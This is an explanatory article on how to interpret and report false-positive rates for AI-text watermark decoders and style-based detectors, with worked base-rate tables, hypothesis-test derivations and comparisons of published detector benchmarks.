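# False-positive rates and base rates in text provenance detection: what a low error figure means and how to report it

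## What a text provenance detector reports and how its errors are counted

A text provenance detector reports whether a passage carries signs of coming from a particular AI system. The usual sign is a watermark, a statistical pattern that the system leaves in its choice of words. Watermark detectors make two kinds of error. They flag some texts that carry no watermark, and they miss some that do. Developers tend to report the first kind as a false-positive rate, which is the share of texts without the watermark that the detector flags. A reader can't tell from a 1% rate alone how likely a particular flag is to be wrong.

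Text provenance detection has become a practical matter by late 2026, as major AI providers have begun marking the text their models generate. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024. In August 2026, a provision of the EU's AI Act began requiring providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports roughly 190 signatories to the accompanying code of practice. Anthropic now marks text from its Claude models worldwide, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists many models that predate the rules. OpenAI said in October that it would add a watermark called textGrain to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

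Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot run the check themselves. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organizations, among others. OpenAI takes applications only from researchers and expert organizations and, in a statement quoted by Rijo, gives "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" as its reason. So the people who receive a result will often have some power over the writer, and they will have to decide how far they can rely on it.

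### How a keyed watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "the capital of Germany is", nearly all the probability is on "Berlin". Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives an example with more choice, a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would work about equally well. The software ordinarily uses a random number to choose between them.

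With a keyed watermark, the software instead derives that random number from a secret key and the few words just before the gap. Different preceding words give a different number, so the model doesn't favor "grey" overall. It will write "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next, and a reader notices nothing. But someone who holds the key can repeat the derivation and check whether the words on the page are the ones those numbers favor. Anthropic compares this to a board game whose players use the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays normally, but anyone with a record of the moves and a table of the digits could work out that the moves came from pi.

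Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Raschka explains a simplified version in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*. A set of scoring functions uses the key and the preceding words to give every candidate word 0s and 1s that look random. With three functions, "gray" might get 1, 0, 1 and "overcast" 0, 1, 0. The software then draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can enter several times, and runs a knockout tournament between them. The first function's scores decide the first round, the second function's scores decide the next, and so on, with ties broken at random. The winner goes into the text. Words with more 1s win more often than they otherwise would, so an excess of 1s builds up over many words.

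A watermark decoder is a detector that has the key. It recomputes the 0s and 1s for each word in the finished text, adds them up, and averages the totals across words, without needing the language model or the original prompt. In text unrelated to the key, each function returns a 1 about half the time, so three functions should average around 1.5 per word. Watermarked text averages higher. In his toy example, Raschka sets the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text, at 2. The detector flags a text that averages 2.23 but not a version with two words swapped, which averages 1.71.

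Real systems use far more functions and much longer passages than this toy example, but they produce false positives for the same reason. A person who has never used Claude will sometimes pick a word that the key happens to favor. Most such writers score near the average, but a few score well above it by chance, and if enough people submit enough texts, some will cross the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces these false positives but makes the detector miss more text that carries the mark.

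Watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages, because chance variation averages out while the watermark signal accumulates. Nemecek and colleagues tested this by running the public SynthID-Text code on two openly available models, with the threshold set at each length so that 1% of unmarked outputs would be flagged. Their decoder caught 39% of marked prose passages at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400. On computer code it did barely better than chance. Code leaves the model little freedom in choosing the next token, and most of the code samples were short. These figures are for the published method with one simple way of scoring, and the companies' own decoders may do better. But the detection rate varied this much while the false-positive rate was held at 1%, which shows how little a false-positive rate implies about how many marked passages a detector misses.

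### Detectors that have no key

Many people know AI detection through style-based detectors, such as the commercial tool Pangram, which classify a text from the writing itself and need no cooperation from the AI company. The statistician Ambuj Tewari describes the usual way to build one, which is to collect a large body of texts labeled human or AI and train a classifier to tell them apart, much as one would build a spam filter. Other methods that need no watermark key measure how probable a text's exact sequence of words is under a given AI model, on the theory that a model assigns high probability to its own output. Tewari (2025) writes in *It’s starting to look like we’ll never come up with a good way…* that a watermark shifts the problem "from detection to verification", since the key supplies information that the text alone does not contain.

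The two kinds of tool make errors for different reasons. A style-based detector can mistake plain, predictable human English for AI writing because the two overlap in style. Nemecek and colleagues cite earlier work in which such detectors flagged non-native English writers at elevated rates. They point out that this finding does not carry over directly to a decoder, which checks for the pattern of one key, not for style.

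They write that a threshold sets the decoder's false-positive rate, whereas a keyless detector depends on how distinguishable the two populations are. This contrast seems a little too simple. Style-based detectors have thresholds too, and their makers can make the false-positive rate on any given sample as low as they like if they accept missing more AI text. The important difference is that a style-based detector's rate comes only from counting errors on a set of test texts, and may differ for other writers, whereas a decoder's developer can also calculate a rate from the randomness that the key introduces. Only measurement can show whether the calculated rate holds for real text.

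Style-based tools and watermark decoders also define the false-positive rate differently. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), which benchmarks style-based tools, defines it as the proportion of human-written text that a tool classifies as AI-generated. For a watermark decoder, the rate covers all text without the watermark in question, including a great deal of AI writing. If two products both advertise 1%, their rates may therefore cover quite different sets of text.

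### A million texts

Suppose an organization runs a decoder over 1,000,000 texts, and 1% of them carry the mark. The decoder flags 80% of the marked texts and 1% of the unmarked ones. OpenAI reports roughly this performance for 200-token passages about psychology.

| | Marked | Unmarked | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 9,900 | 17,900 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 980,100 | 982,100 |
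| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of checked texts that are marked, here 10,000 of 1,000,000, or 1%. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of marked texts that the detector flags, here 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that it flags, here 9,900 of 990,000, or 1%.

Someone holding a flagged text needs the predictive value, which is the share of flagged texts that really are marked. Here it is 8,000 of 17,900, or about 45%. The other 55% of flagged texts are not marked, and this share is called the false discovery share. It can be this high without any malfunction because the decoder's 1% error rate applies to 99 times as many texts as its 80% success rate.

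A 1% false-positive rate means that the detector flags 1% of unmarked texts. It is easy to misread this as meaning that 1% of flags are wrong, or that a flagged text is 99% certain to carry the mark. A teacher or an editor looking at a flagged text wants to know how likely it is to carry the mark, which the false-positive rate alone does not measure.

Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here. The decoder gives the right result for 988,100 of the million texts, or 98.8%, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 99%. The detection rate also affects the predictive value. If it were 39%, as Nemecek and colleagues measured at 200 tokens, instead of 80%, the same million texts would produce 3,900 correct flags and the same 9,900 wrong ones, and the predictive value would fall to about 28%.

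Some detectors have more than two possible outputs. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google's released decoder has two thresholds and returns "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain". A tester can count the uncertain texts as not flagged or exclude them. Excluding them shrinks the denominators of both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, so both rates rise even though the decoder hasn't changed. Testers should state which method they used when they publish a figure.

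### What changes with the mix of texts

For any fixed kind of unmarked text, a detector's false-positive rate doesn't depend on how common marked text is, although people sometimes say the rate is worse where marked text is rare. The rate is calculated only from unmarked texts. If half of the million texts were marked, the decoder would still flag 1% of the unmarked ones, now 5,000 of 500,000. It would also flag 400,000 marked ones, so nearly 99% of its flags would be right. A change in the proportion of marked texts can therefore greatly change how likely a flag is to be right without changing the false-positive rate.

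The words "fixed kind" matter because an organization's unmarked texts are usually a mixture. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the decoder flags 0.5% of ordinary essays and 3% of form letters, and that the 990,000 unmarked texts are four-fifths essays and one-fifth form letters. The essays produce 3,960 wrong flags and the letters 5,940, for a total of 9,900, which is the 1% in the table. If next year's 990,000 unmarked texts are half essays and half letters, the pooled rate rises to 1.75% and the wrong flags to 17,325, although the decoder's error rate for each kind of text is unchanged. A pooled false-positive rate therefore describes a detector together with a particular collection of texts, and it may not hold for a different collection.

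### Unmarked does not mean human

Each company's decoder tests for that company's own key. An essay written entirely by Gemini counts as unmarked for Claude's decoder, so flagging it is a false positive even though a machine wrote it. Not flagging it is correct, but a reader who takes that result as proof of human writing makes an error that the table doesn't count. Anthropic writes that its key can be used to answer only one question: "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?"

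A detector can fail to flag text that Claude wrote. According to Anthropic, this can happen when the passage is very short, when someone has paraphrased it heavily or mixed it into other writing, or when it comes from a model that did not yet support marking. Unusual sampling settings can also make the mark unreliable for some older models.

A correct flag shows only that the system was involved in producing the words, not that it was the author. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could end up with an AI signature on them. According to Anthropic, a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, but correcting only grammar and punctuation changes a handful of words, perhaps too few to register.

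Suppose a person writes a press release in French and Claude translates it into English. If a decoder flags the translation, the table counts the result as a correct detection because the mark is present. But if the rule being enforced is that a human must have written the release, the author has good reason to call the accusation false. The false-positive rate doesn't include such cases, because the error lies in how the rule's enforcers interpret the mark. Earp (2026) argues in *Watermarks are not the solution* that, in academic publishing, even flawless detection might track human intellectual contribution poorly. *DHMark* (2026), a proposal for a watermark that outsiders could verify without the secret key, treats a positive result as evidence that the issuer's mark is in the text, not as proof that the whole document came from the issuer unaltered.

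Mixed text is also hard to classify when counting errors. The usual false-positive calculation assumes that a text carries no watermark, and human prose with a few sentences from a model doesn't fit well into either the watermarked or the unwatermarked category. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such text, and outsiders cannot measure the rate for Claude until they have access to a detector that reports its score. Yet drafts that people wrote with some help from a chatbot are probably among the most common texts that a school or publisher will submit for checking.

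## The case for a false-positive rate guaranteed by the watermark's design

A passage that somebody wrote with no influence from the key is much easier to classify than a mixed draft. Many watermark researchers think the decoder's error rate on such passages follows from how the watermark works, so nobody has to collect test essays to measure it. In *TextSeal*, a paper on a text watermark from Meta, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) derive what they call "an exact false positive rate". Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) write in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* that watermarking can "essentially prove — rather than predict" where a text came from.

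### Why the writer should not matter

If a student writes an essay by hand and a company then draws a secret key at random, the essay can't depend on the key. When the decoder uses the key to assign a value to each word, those values are as random as coin flips made after the essay was finished. This is true whether the student writes plainly or ornately, and even if they started learning English last year. It also holds if the key is older than the essay, as long as the essay contains no text generated with the key.

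Zhao and colleagues define false positives by the probability that a randomly drawn key makes the decoder flag any given fixed text. The text can come from a person or from another language model, with any sampling method, as long as its source did not use the key.

Watermark detection can be treated as a hypothesis test. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that divides words into a green list and a red list. The null hypothesis is that the text "is generated with no knowledge of the red list rule". If that is true, the text's score follows a known distribution, so the decoder can calculate a p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high as the text being tested. A decoder that flags every text with a p-value of 0.01 or less should flag 1% of unmarked texts. This calculated figure is the nominal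 false-positive rate. According to Ramchandran, Jordan and colleagues (2023), all statistical watermarks before theirs fit this framework.

One kind of detector doesn't need a formula for the distribution. Stanford CRFM's *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes a permutation test that scores the text against the real key, then against many random keys, and counts how often a random key scores at least as well. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute summary of the research lists the ability to "compute exact p-values" among the important features of watermarking. The test gets slow at strict thresholds because lower p-values require more random keys. With 999 of them, the lowest p-value it can return is 1 in 1,000.

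The argument depends on the key's values behaving like independent random numbers, which they do only approximately in real systems. The values at each position depend partly on the words just before it, so they are not independent of the text. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, concedes that the usual statistical assumptions are therefore not strictly correct, but thinks cryptographic arguments could in principle justify them, with some changes to how the software generates the numbers. The assumptions fail most obviously when text repeats, because the same words in the same context get the same values every time.

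### Counting green tokens

The green-list test is the easiest to work through by hand. At each step, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' software uses the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into green and red tokens. The developer sets the green share, written γ. The software then raises the probability of every green token a little. This has almost no effect where only one word fits, but where several fit, the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. The decoder repeats the splits and counts the green tokens.

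Let G be the number of green tokens among T tokens. Unmarked text should have about γT of them, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that expectation:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

In long unmarked texts, z roughly follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, so the false-positive rate can be calculated for any threshold. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging texts with z above 4, which gives about 3 false positives per 100,000 unmarked texts.

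With γ = 0.25, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.12. If the decoder counts 75, z is 25/6.12, or about 4.08, and the normal curve gives a p-value of about 2 in 100,000. But if each token independently has a one-in-four chance of being green, the exact distribution of the count is binomial, and the probability of 75 or more is about 6 in 100,000. A developer who set the threshold at 75 and promised the false-positive rate from the normal curve would get nearly three times as many false positives as promised.

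*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the z-test is typically used for large samples, where the normal curve is a good fit. When γ is below one half, the binomial distribution has a longer upper tail than the normal curve, and the mismatch is worse for short texts and extreme scores. Kirchenbauer and colleagues open their paper with a 36-token passage that has 28 green tokens, where chance would give 9. They put the probability at about 6 in 100 trillion, but the binomial calculation gives about 5 in 100 billion, several hundred times more. Either figure supports the same decision about that passage, but the difference is a reason not to take a very small p-value literally. When γ = 0.5, the normal curve can instead overstate the probability. A text of 16 tokens, all green, has a z of exactly 4, and its true probability is 1 in 65,536, about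 half what the normal curve gives.

*A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) rejects the normal approximation because, at 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, it always gave lower p-values than the paper's more cautious test. That comparison alone is weak evidence against the approximation, since a cautious upper bound will lie above the true probability even where the approximation is good. The binomial calculation is a fairer check, and it is fast enough that there seems little reason to use the approximation at all.

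Even the binomial figure is exact only if each token gets its color independently. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that Kirchenbauer and colleagues fix the size of the green list, which makes the colors slightly dependent on one another. It draws each color separately instead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens this dependence should hardly matter, but repetition matters more. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time the pair occurs, so a human-written article about Barack Obama could collect dozens of green tokens from a single random draw. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each such pair only once. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) instead corrects the score for repeated contexts, and proves that the z-test then controls the false-positive rate in long texts, provided no single context makes up too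 much of the text.

### Gumbel-max and tournament scores

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a different scheme, which goes by the name Gumbel-max. The key and the preceding words give every candidate token a number R between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the model's own probability for that token. Averaged over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as the model would have chosen it. The winners tend to have high values of R, however, and the decoder looks for those by adding up

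S = −Σ ln(1 − R)

over the T tokens of the text. In unmarked text, R is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each term then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the sum follows a distribution called Gamma(T,1), whose mean and variance are both T. This derivation needs no bell curve. An unmarked passage of 200 tokens scores 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. A threshold of about 234 gives a nominal rate of 1%, and a threshold of about 275 gives one in a million. A developer who used the normal approximation for the stricter rate would set the threshold at 267 and get roughly eight in a million.

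Sander and colleagues call the rate exact for this plain sum. Their final detector combines the scores from two keys and gives more weight to tokens where several options were plausible. The weighted sum no longer follows Gamma(T,1), so they approximate its distribution with another Gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance.

OpenAI's textGrain uses a sum of the same form. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes a detector that adds up −log(1−Y), where Y is again uniform between 0 and 1 for unmarked text. Its scores on unmarked text therefore follow the same Gamma distribution, although the two systems choose words differently. The developer can also change the formula. Lattimore replaces the logarithm with a function that should need fewer tokens and finds the new threshold by simulating uniform random numbers, so neither step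 requires human-written text.

For SynthID-Text, the simplest score is the average of the tournament's 0s and 1s over every word and every function, which should be 0.5 for unmarked text. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, give the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate as

0.5 + z* / (2√(mT))

where m is the number of functions and z* is the point on the normal curve that unmarked text exceeds at that rate, about 2.33 for 1%. With 30 functions and 200 tokens there are 6,000 coin flips, and the threshold is about 51.5% ones for a rate of 1% and 53.1% for one in a million. SynthID-Text also has a Bayesian score, which depends on an estimate of how common marked text is.

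### One green list for every text

Zhao and colleagues simplified the green-list method by using a single list, whatever the preceding word. If someone changes a word, the colors of its neighbors stay the same, so the watermark survives editing better. But repetition becomes a much bigger problem. If "the" is green, every "the" in the passage is green, and the count no longer follows a binomial distribution.

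Their theorem deals with this through two measures of how repetitive the text is. C_max is the number of times the most common token occurs. V is the sum of the squared counts of all the different tokens, divided by T. To put it another way, take each position in the text, note how often its token occurs in the whole text, and average those numbers. V is 1 if no token repeats, and it equals T if the text is one token over and over. For any fixed text and any error rate α, the theorem guarantees that z will reach

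√(64 V ln(9/α) / (1−γ)) + 16 C_max ln(9/α) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

with a probability of at most α. A decoder can work out V and C_max from the text in front of it and set a separate threshold for each text, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below α for all of them. The more repetitive the text, the higher the threshold. In an extreme case that Zhao and colleagues discuss, a text that just repeats "goal" like a football commentator, either every token is green or none is, and no useful bound exists.

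The theorem assumes nothing about the writer, but it is of no practical use at ordinary lengths. For 200 tokens with no repeats, γ = 0.25 and α = 1%, the formula gives a threshold of about 42. The highest z a 200-token text can have, with every token green, is about 24.5, so the decoder would never flag anything. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) makes a similar but more general objection, that the scheme does not appear to offer both low false positives for every possible text and reliable detection of the model's own unedited output. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues instead used a threshold of 6, which they call empirical.

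Much of the trouble seems to come from the large constants in the proof, so a rougher calculation gives a better idea of the actual risk. With a single fixed list, the variance of z for an unmarked text is very close to V, whereas the ordinary test assumes it is 1. Suppose V is 4, which is plausible for English prose, since ten uses of "the" and ten commas in 200 tokens already contribute 1. The standard deviation of z is then 2, so a z of 4.08 is only about two standard deviations above average. An unmarked text has about a 2% chance of scoring at least that high, a thousand times the 2 in 100,000 that the uncorrected test gives. The guarantee that the false-positive rate doesn't depend on the writer therefore fails here unless the decoder corrects for repetition.

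The theorem's guarantee is also an average over all the lists the company might have drawn, but the company draws one and keeps it. If that list includes "the" and the comma, nearly every English passage gets a higher score. The false-positive rate for that list can then be well above the average, even though the guarantee holds. Changing the list with the preceding words reduces this problem but doesn't quite remove it, because some word pairs are common too.

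### Strict thresholds as an answer to the base-rate problem

Supporters of calculated rates argue that a watermark decoder can overcome the problem of low base rates because its developer can choose a false-positive rate far below the 1% that produced 9,900 wrong flags in the example of a million texts. At Kirchenbauer and colleagues' threshold of z = 4, the 990,000 unmarked texts would produce about 30 wrong flags. A rate of one in a million would produce about one, and a rate of one in a billion would probably produce none. If the decoder still catches most marked texts, it hardly matters whether they make up 1% of the total or half of it, so nobody needs to know the base rate.

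How strict the threshold should be depends on the use. The LessWrong post *is text watermarking a lost cause* calls for a mark that is almost impossible for ordinary text to carry by accident. A commenter replied that "almost impossible" needs a definition, because the standard of evidence for court differs from the standard for sending a threatening letter or enforcing an internal rule. A calculated p-value at least lets each user choose a threshold that suits their purpose.

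In Lattimore's analysis, as in earlier ones, the length of text needed for detection grows roughly with the logarithm of 1 divided by the false-positive rate. Under the normal approximation, reducing that rate ten-million-fold, from 1% to one in a billion, requires less than seven times as much text.

### What strictness costs in length and detection

Seven times as much text is often more than there is. Suppose again that γ = 0.25. A decoder has about even odds of flagging a marked text when the expected z equals the threshold, and solving for the length gives

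T = z*² γ(1−γ) / (g−γ)²

where z* is the threshold and g is the share of green tokens in marked text.

| Green share in marked text | Tokens needed at a 1% rate | Tokens needed at one in a billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 16 | 108 |
| 35% | 101 | 675 |

The shortest of these lengths is approximate, because the bell curve fits poorly at 16 tokens. Even the strictest threshold requires only a paragraph of text when the watermark is strong, but 675 tokens, perhaps 500 words, when it is weak. The decoder would still miss half of the weakly marked texts of that length.

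How far the green share rises depends mostly on how much choice the model has. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, argues that nearly every output was already one of a vast number of about equally good options, so a watermark has plenty of opportunity to influence the choice. That seems right for an essay, but much less so for a proof or a list of names. Researchers measure this freedom as entropy, which is 0 when the next word is certain and, in the units used here, about 0.69 when two words are equally likely. For Gumbel-max, Sander and colleagues show that marked text scores on average at least T, the number of tokens, plus 0.645 times its total entropy. A 200-token passage with an entropy of 0.5 per token would therefore average at least 264, which is well above the 1% threshold of 234 but may fall short of the one-in-a-million threshold of 275. A better test can't completely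 remove this dependence on entropy. Ramchandran and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the number of tokens that any watermark needs, and that number rises steeply as the entropy per token falls.

The same trade-off appears when we start from a detection rate. The table below illustrates it with hypothetical figures, not measurements of any product. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for marked and unmarked text, that the watermark is equally strong in every passage, and that the decoder detects 80% of marked 200-token passages at a 1% false-positive rate.

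| False-positive rate | Caught at 200 tokens | Caught at 400 tokens | Caught at 800 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 80% | 98% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29% | 78% | over 99% |
| 1 in a million | 6% | 39% | 94% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.2% | 6% | 63% |

At 200 tokens, the decoder that caught four passages in five now catches about one in eighteen. This also weakens the claim that a strict threshold works at any base rate. If only 100 of the million texts are marked and every text is 200 tokens long, a one-in-a-million threshold yields about six correct flags and one false one, so roughly 15% of the flags are wrong. At 800 tokens, it would yield about 94 correct flags and one false one. A strict threshold solves the base-rate problem for long texts, but its main effect on short ones is that the decoder flags very few of them.

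The model probably overstates how many marked texts a stricter threshold would miss, because real passages differ in how strongly they carry the mark. The 20% that the decoder misses at the 1% rate may be mostly texts with little entropy, while the rest score far enough above the threshold that a stricter one would still catch most of them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 500 passages of 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5. Marked text had on average about 160 green tokens, where chance would give 100. The decoder caught 98.4% of the passages at z = 4, including all 375 with the most entropy. On those averages, even a threshold with a one-in-a-billion false-positive rate would catch most of the marked text.

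That watermark was strong because it shifted the model's probabilities toward green words, which can make the writing worse. Sander and colleagues distinguish such methods from Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text, which leave the probability of each word unchanged on average over keys. OpenAI gave up still more signal with textGrain. Under Gumbel-max, a given key and context always produce the same word, so the same prompt can keep returning the same answer. textGrain leaves some of the choice to chance, which keeps the output more varied but weakens the link between the key and the words. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that no test can detect the watermark in some long and heavily edited passages produced with the basic form of textGrain, although a decoder could still detect a Gumbel-max watermark under the same conditions. The detection score for unmarked text follows the same Gamma distribution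 under both schemes, so both can have the same nominal false-positive rate, however much marked text each of them misses.

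## The case for comparing detectors at a fixed, measured false-positive rate

Style-based detectors have no key for calculating a false-positive rate, so testers have to count errors on texts of known origin. Some researchers, including Nemecek and colleagues, do the same with watermark decoders. To compare tools, many evaluators have used accuracy or the area under the curve. Increasingly, they fix the false-positive rate at 1% or lower and report the share of AI text each detector catches at that rate.

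### Accuracy and the area under the curve

Accuracy is the share of all texts that a detector classifies correctly. Test sets often contain equal numbers of human and AI texts, so the base rate of AI text is 50%. A detector that catches 80% of AI texts and flags 1% of human ones is 89.5% accurate on such a set. A detector that catches 95% and flags 16% has the same accuracy. But if only 10,000 of a million texts come from an AI, the first detector flags 9,900 human texts and the second flags 158,400.

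*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues against judging attacks by accuracy in a related field, where an attacker guesses whether a record was in a model's training data. It describes two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any person. Both have the same accuracy on a balanced test, but only the first reveals anything definite about anyone. The paper also reports a real attack that was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of records that looked most like training data.

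The area under the curve does not depend on a base rate. The curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so a perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give 0.5. But the area is also the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1%, which matter most to a school, get only a hundredth of the weight in that average.

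Two detectors with the same area can therefore perform very differently at a strict threshold. Suppose we test two detectors on 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts. Detector A scores 900 of the AI texts above every human text and scatters the other 100 at random among the human texts. Detector B scores every AI text above 950 of the human texts but below the other 50, which might be form letters. Both have an area of 0.95.

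| False-positive rate allowed | A catches | B catches |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 0% |
| 10% | 91% | 100% |

B is the better choice for someone who can tolerate a 10% error rate and is useless to someone who can't.

Real detectors show milder versions of this. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a detector with an area of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of AI text at a 1% false-positive rate, and argues that evaluators should make the fixed-rate figure their standard. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, two methods that judge a text by how well language models predict its words. On text an AI had written from scratch, Fast-DetectGPT had the larger area, 0.990 against 0.983, but Binoculars caught slightly more at the 1% rate, 93.5% against 91.2%. The gap was much wider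 on human text an AI had rewritten, where Fast-DetectGPT caught only 31% of the texts despite an area of 0.874.

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, were among the first to fix the false-positive rate in a large shared benchmark. They ran 12 detectors on text from 11 AI models, with each threshold set to flag 5% of the human texts. The detectors could match the high accuracies their makers advertised only at high false-positive rates. Some could not reach a low rate at all. ZeroGPT, a commercial tool, could not go below 16.9%, so it could not be used at 1% regardless of its average performance.

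### The policy cap

Jabarian and Imas apply the fixed-rate approach to tools that schools and employers can buy. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a matching set of similar length. They tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and a free RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had trained on the output of its much older GPT-2 model.

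The three commercial tools look nearly interchangeable by area under the curve. Pangram never fell below 0.997 for any genre and model, OriginalityAI never below 0.98, and GPTZero never below 0.96. RoBERTa was often no better than chance. The commercial tools differed more at a cutoff of 0.5 on each tool's own scale. Pangram flagged no human passages, OriginalityAI flagged 0.11%, and GPTZero flagged 0.71%. OriginalityAI missed 37% of the Claude Opus 4 passages, while GPTZero missed 3% and Pangram 2%. OriginalityAI ranked the passages well, so a different cutoff would have separated them better.

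The same cutoff isn't equivalent across different scoring scales, so Jabarian and Imas also looked for the threshold that maximizes the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. For Pangram, this was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. This method shows each tool at its best, but it is equivalent to maximizing accuracy on a test set that is half human and half AI text. It gives equal weight to false accusations and missed AI texts, which few schools would accept.

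Their "policy cap" reverses the order of decisions. An institution first chooses the largest share of human texts that it is willing to see flagged, which Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* describes as its maximum acceptable rate of false accusations. The evaluator then adjusts every detector's threshold to stay within that cap and compares how much AI text each one misses. These are the results for Claude Opus 4, whose text OriginalityAI and GPTZero found hardest to catch:

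| Cap on false positives | Pangram misses | OriginalityAI misses | GPTZero misses | RoBERTa misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 23% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 14% | 2.9% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 97% |

Pangram ranks first at every false-positive cap. OriginalityAI ranks second at 0.5% and 5%, but GPTZero ranks second at 1%. An evaluator who published only the 1% results would give a school with a 0.5% cap the wrong advice about which of these two is better.

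GPTZero's jump from 2.9% to 100% seems to come from tied scores. Its false-positive rate was 0.71%, or about 14 passages, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those passages apparently had the same top score as nearly all the AI text, so a threshold high enough to exclude them excluded everything. The top row is really a test at a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,000, because one false positive among 1,992 passages is already 0.05%, five times the stated cap, and three of the four detectors had one.

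Jabarian and Imas suggest that a strict cap would suit education because it would rarely flag a student who had used AI only to fix grammar. That may be true, but their data can't confirm it because the human passages predate such help. At a 1% false-positive rate, the three better detectors in Perrone and Romano's test still flagged between 12% and 31% of the human texts that an AI had fully rewritten. Grammar correction changes a text much less, so the flag rate for corrected texts probably lies between 1% and those figures, but someone would have to measure it.

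### "Mixed" verdicts

In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested newer versions of the same three commercial tools. Its human set had 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established writers, divided equally between blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together wrote 297 passages under each of two conditions. In one, the model received five passages by a real author and imitated the style. In the other, it received only a short prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

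Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the text from short prompts, but Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Each missed about a quarter or more of the imitated scientific writing.

Epoch AI used each tool's default verdict instead of equalizing the false-positive rates. Ordinary customers would see the default verdicts, but comparing them can be unfair if one tool flags more of everything. Here the order doesn't change, because Originality.ai made more errors of both kinds on the imitated text. A stricter threshold would have reduced its false positives, but it would still have missed at least as much AI text as it did at the default.

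The miss rates depend on how Epoch AI counted "Mixed" results, which Pangram and GPTZero return when they classify a document as part human and part AI. No passage in the test was mixed, so Epoch AI counted the result as a miss on AI text and would have counted it as a false positive on human text. The published percentages imply that Pangram returned "Mixed" for 12 imitated passages and GPTZero for 6.

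| How to count "Mixed" on imitated AI text | Pangram misses | GPTZero misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| As a miss | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| Leave it out | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| As a detection | 6.1% | 8.8% |

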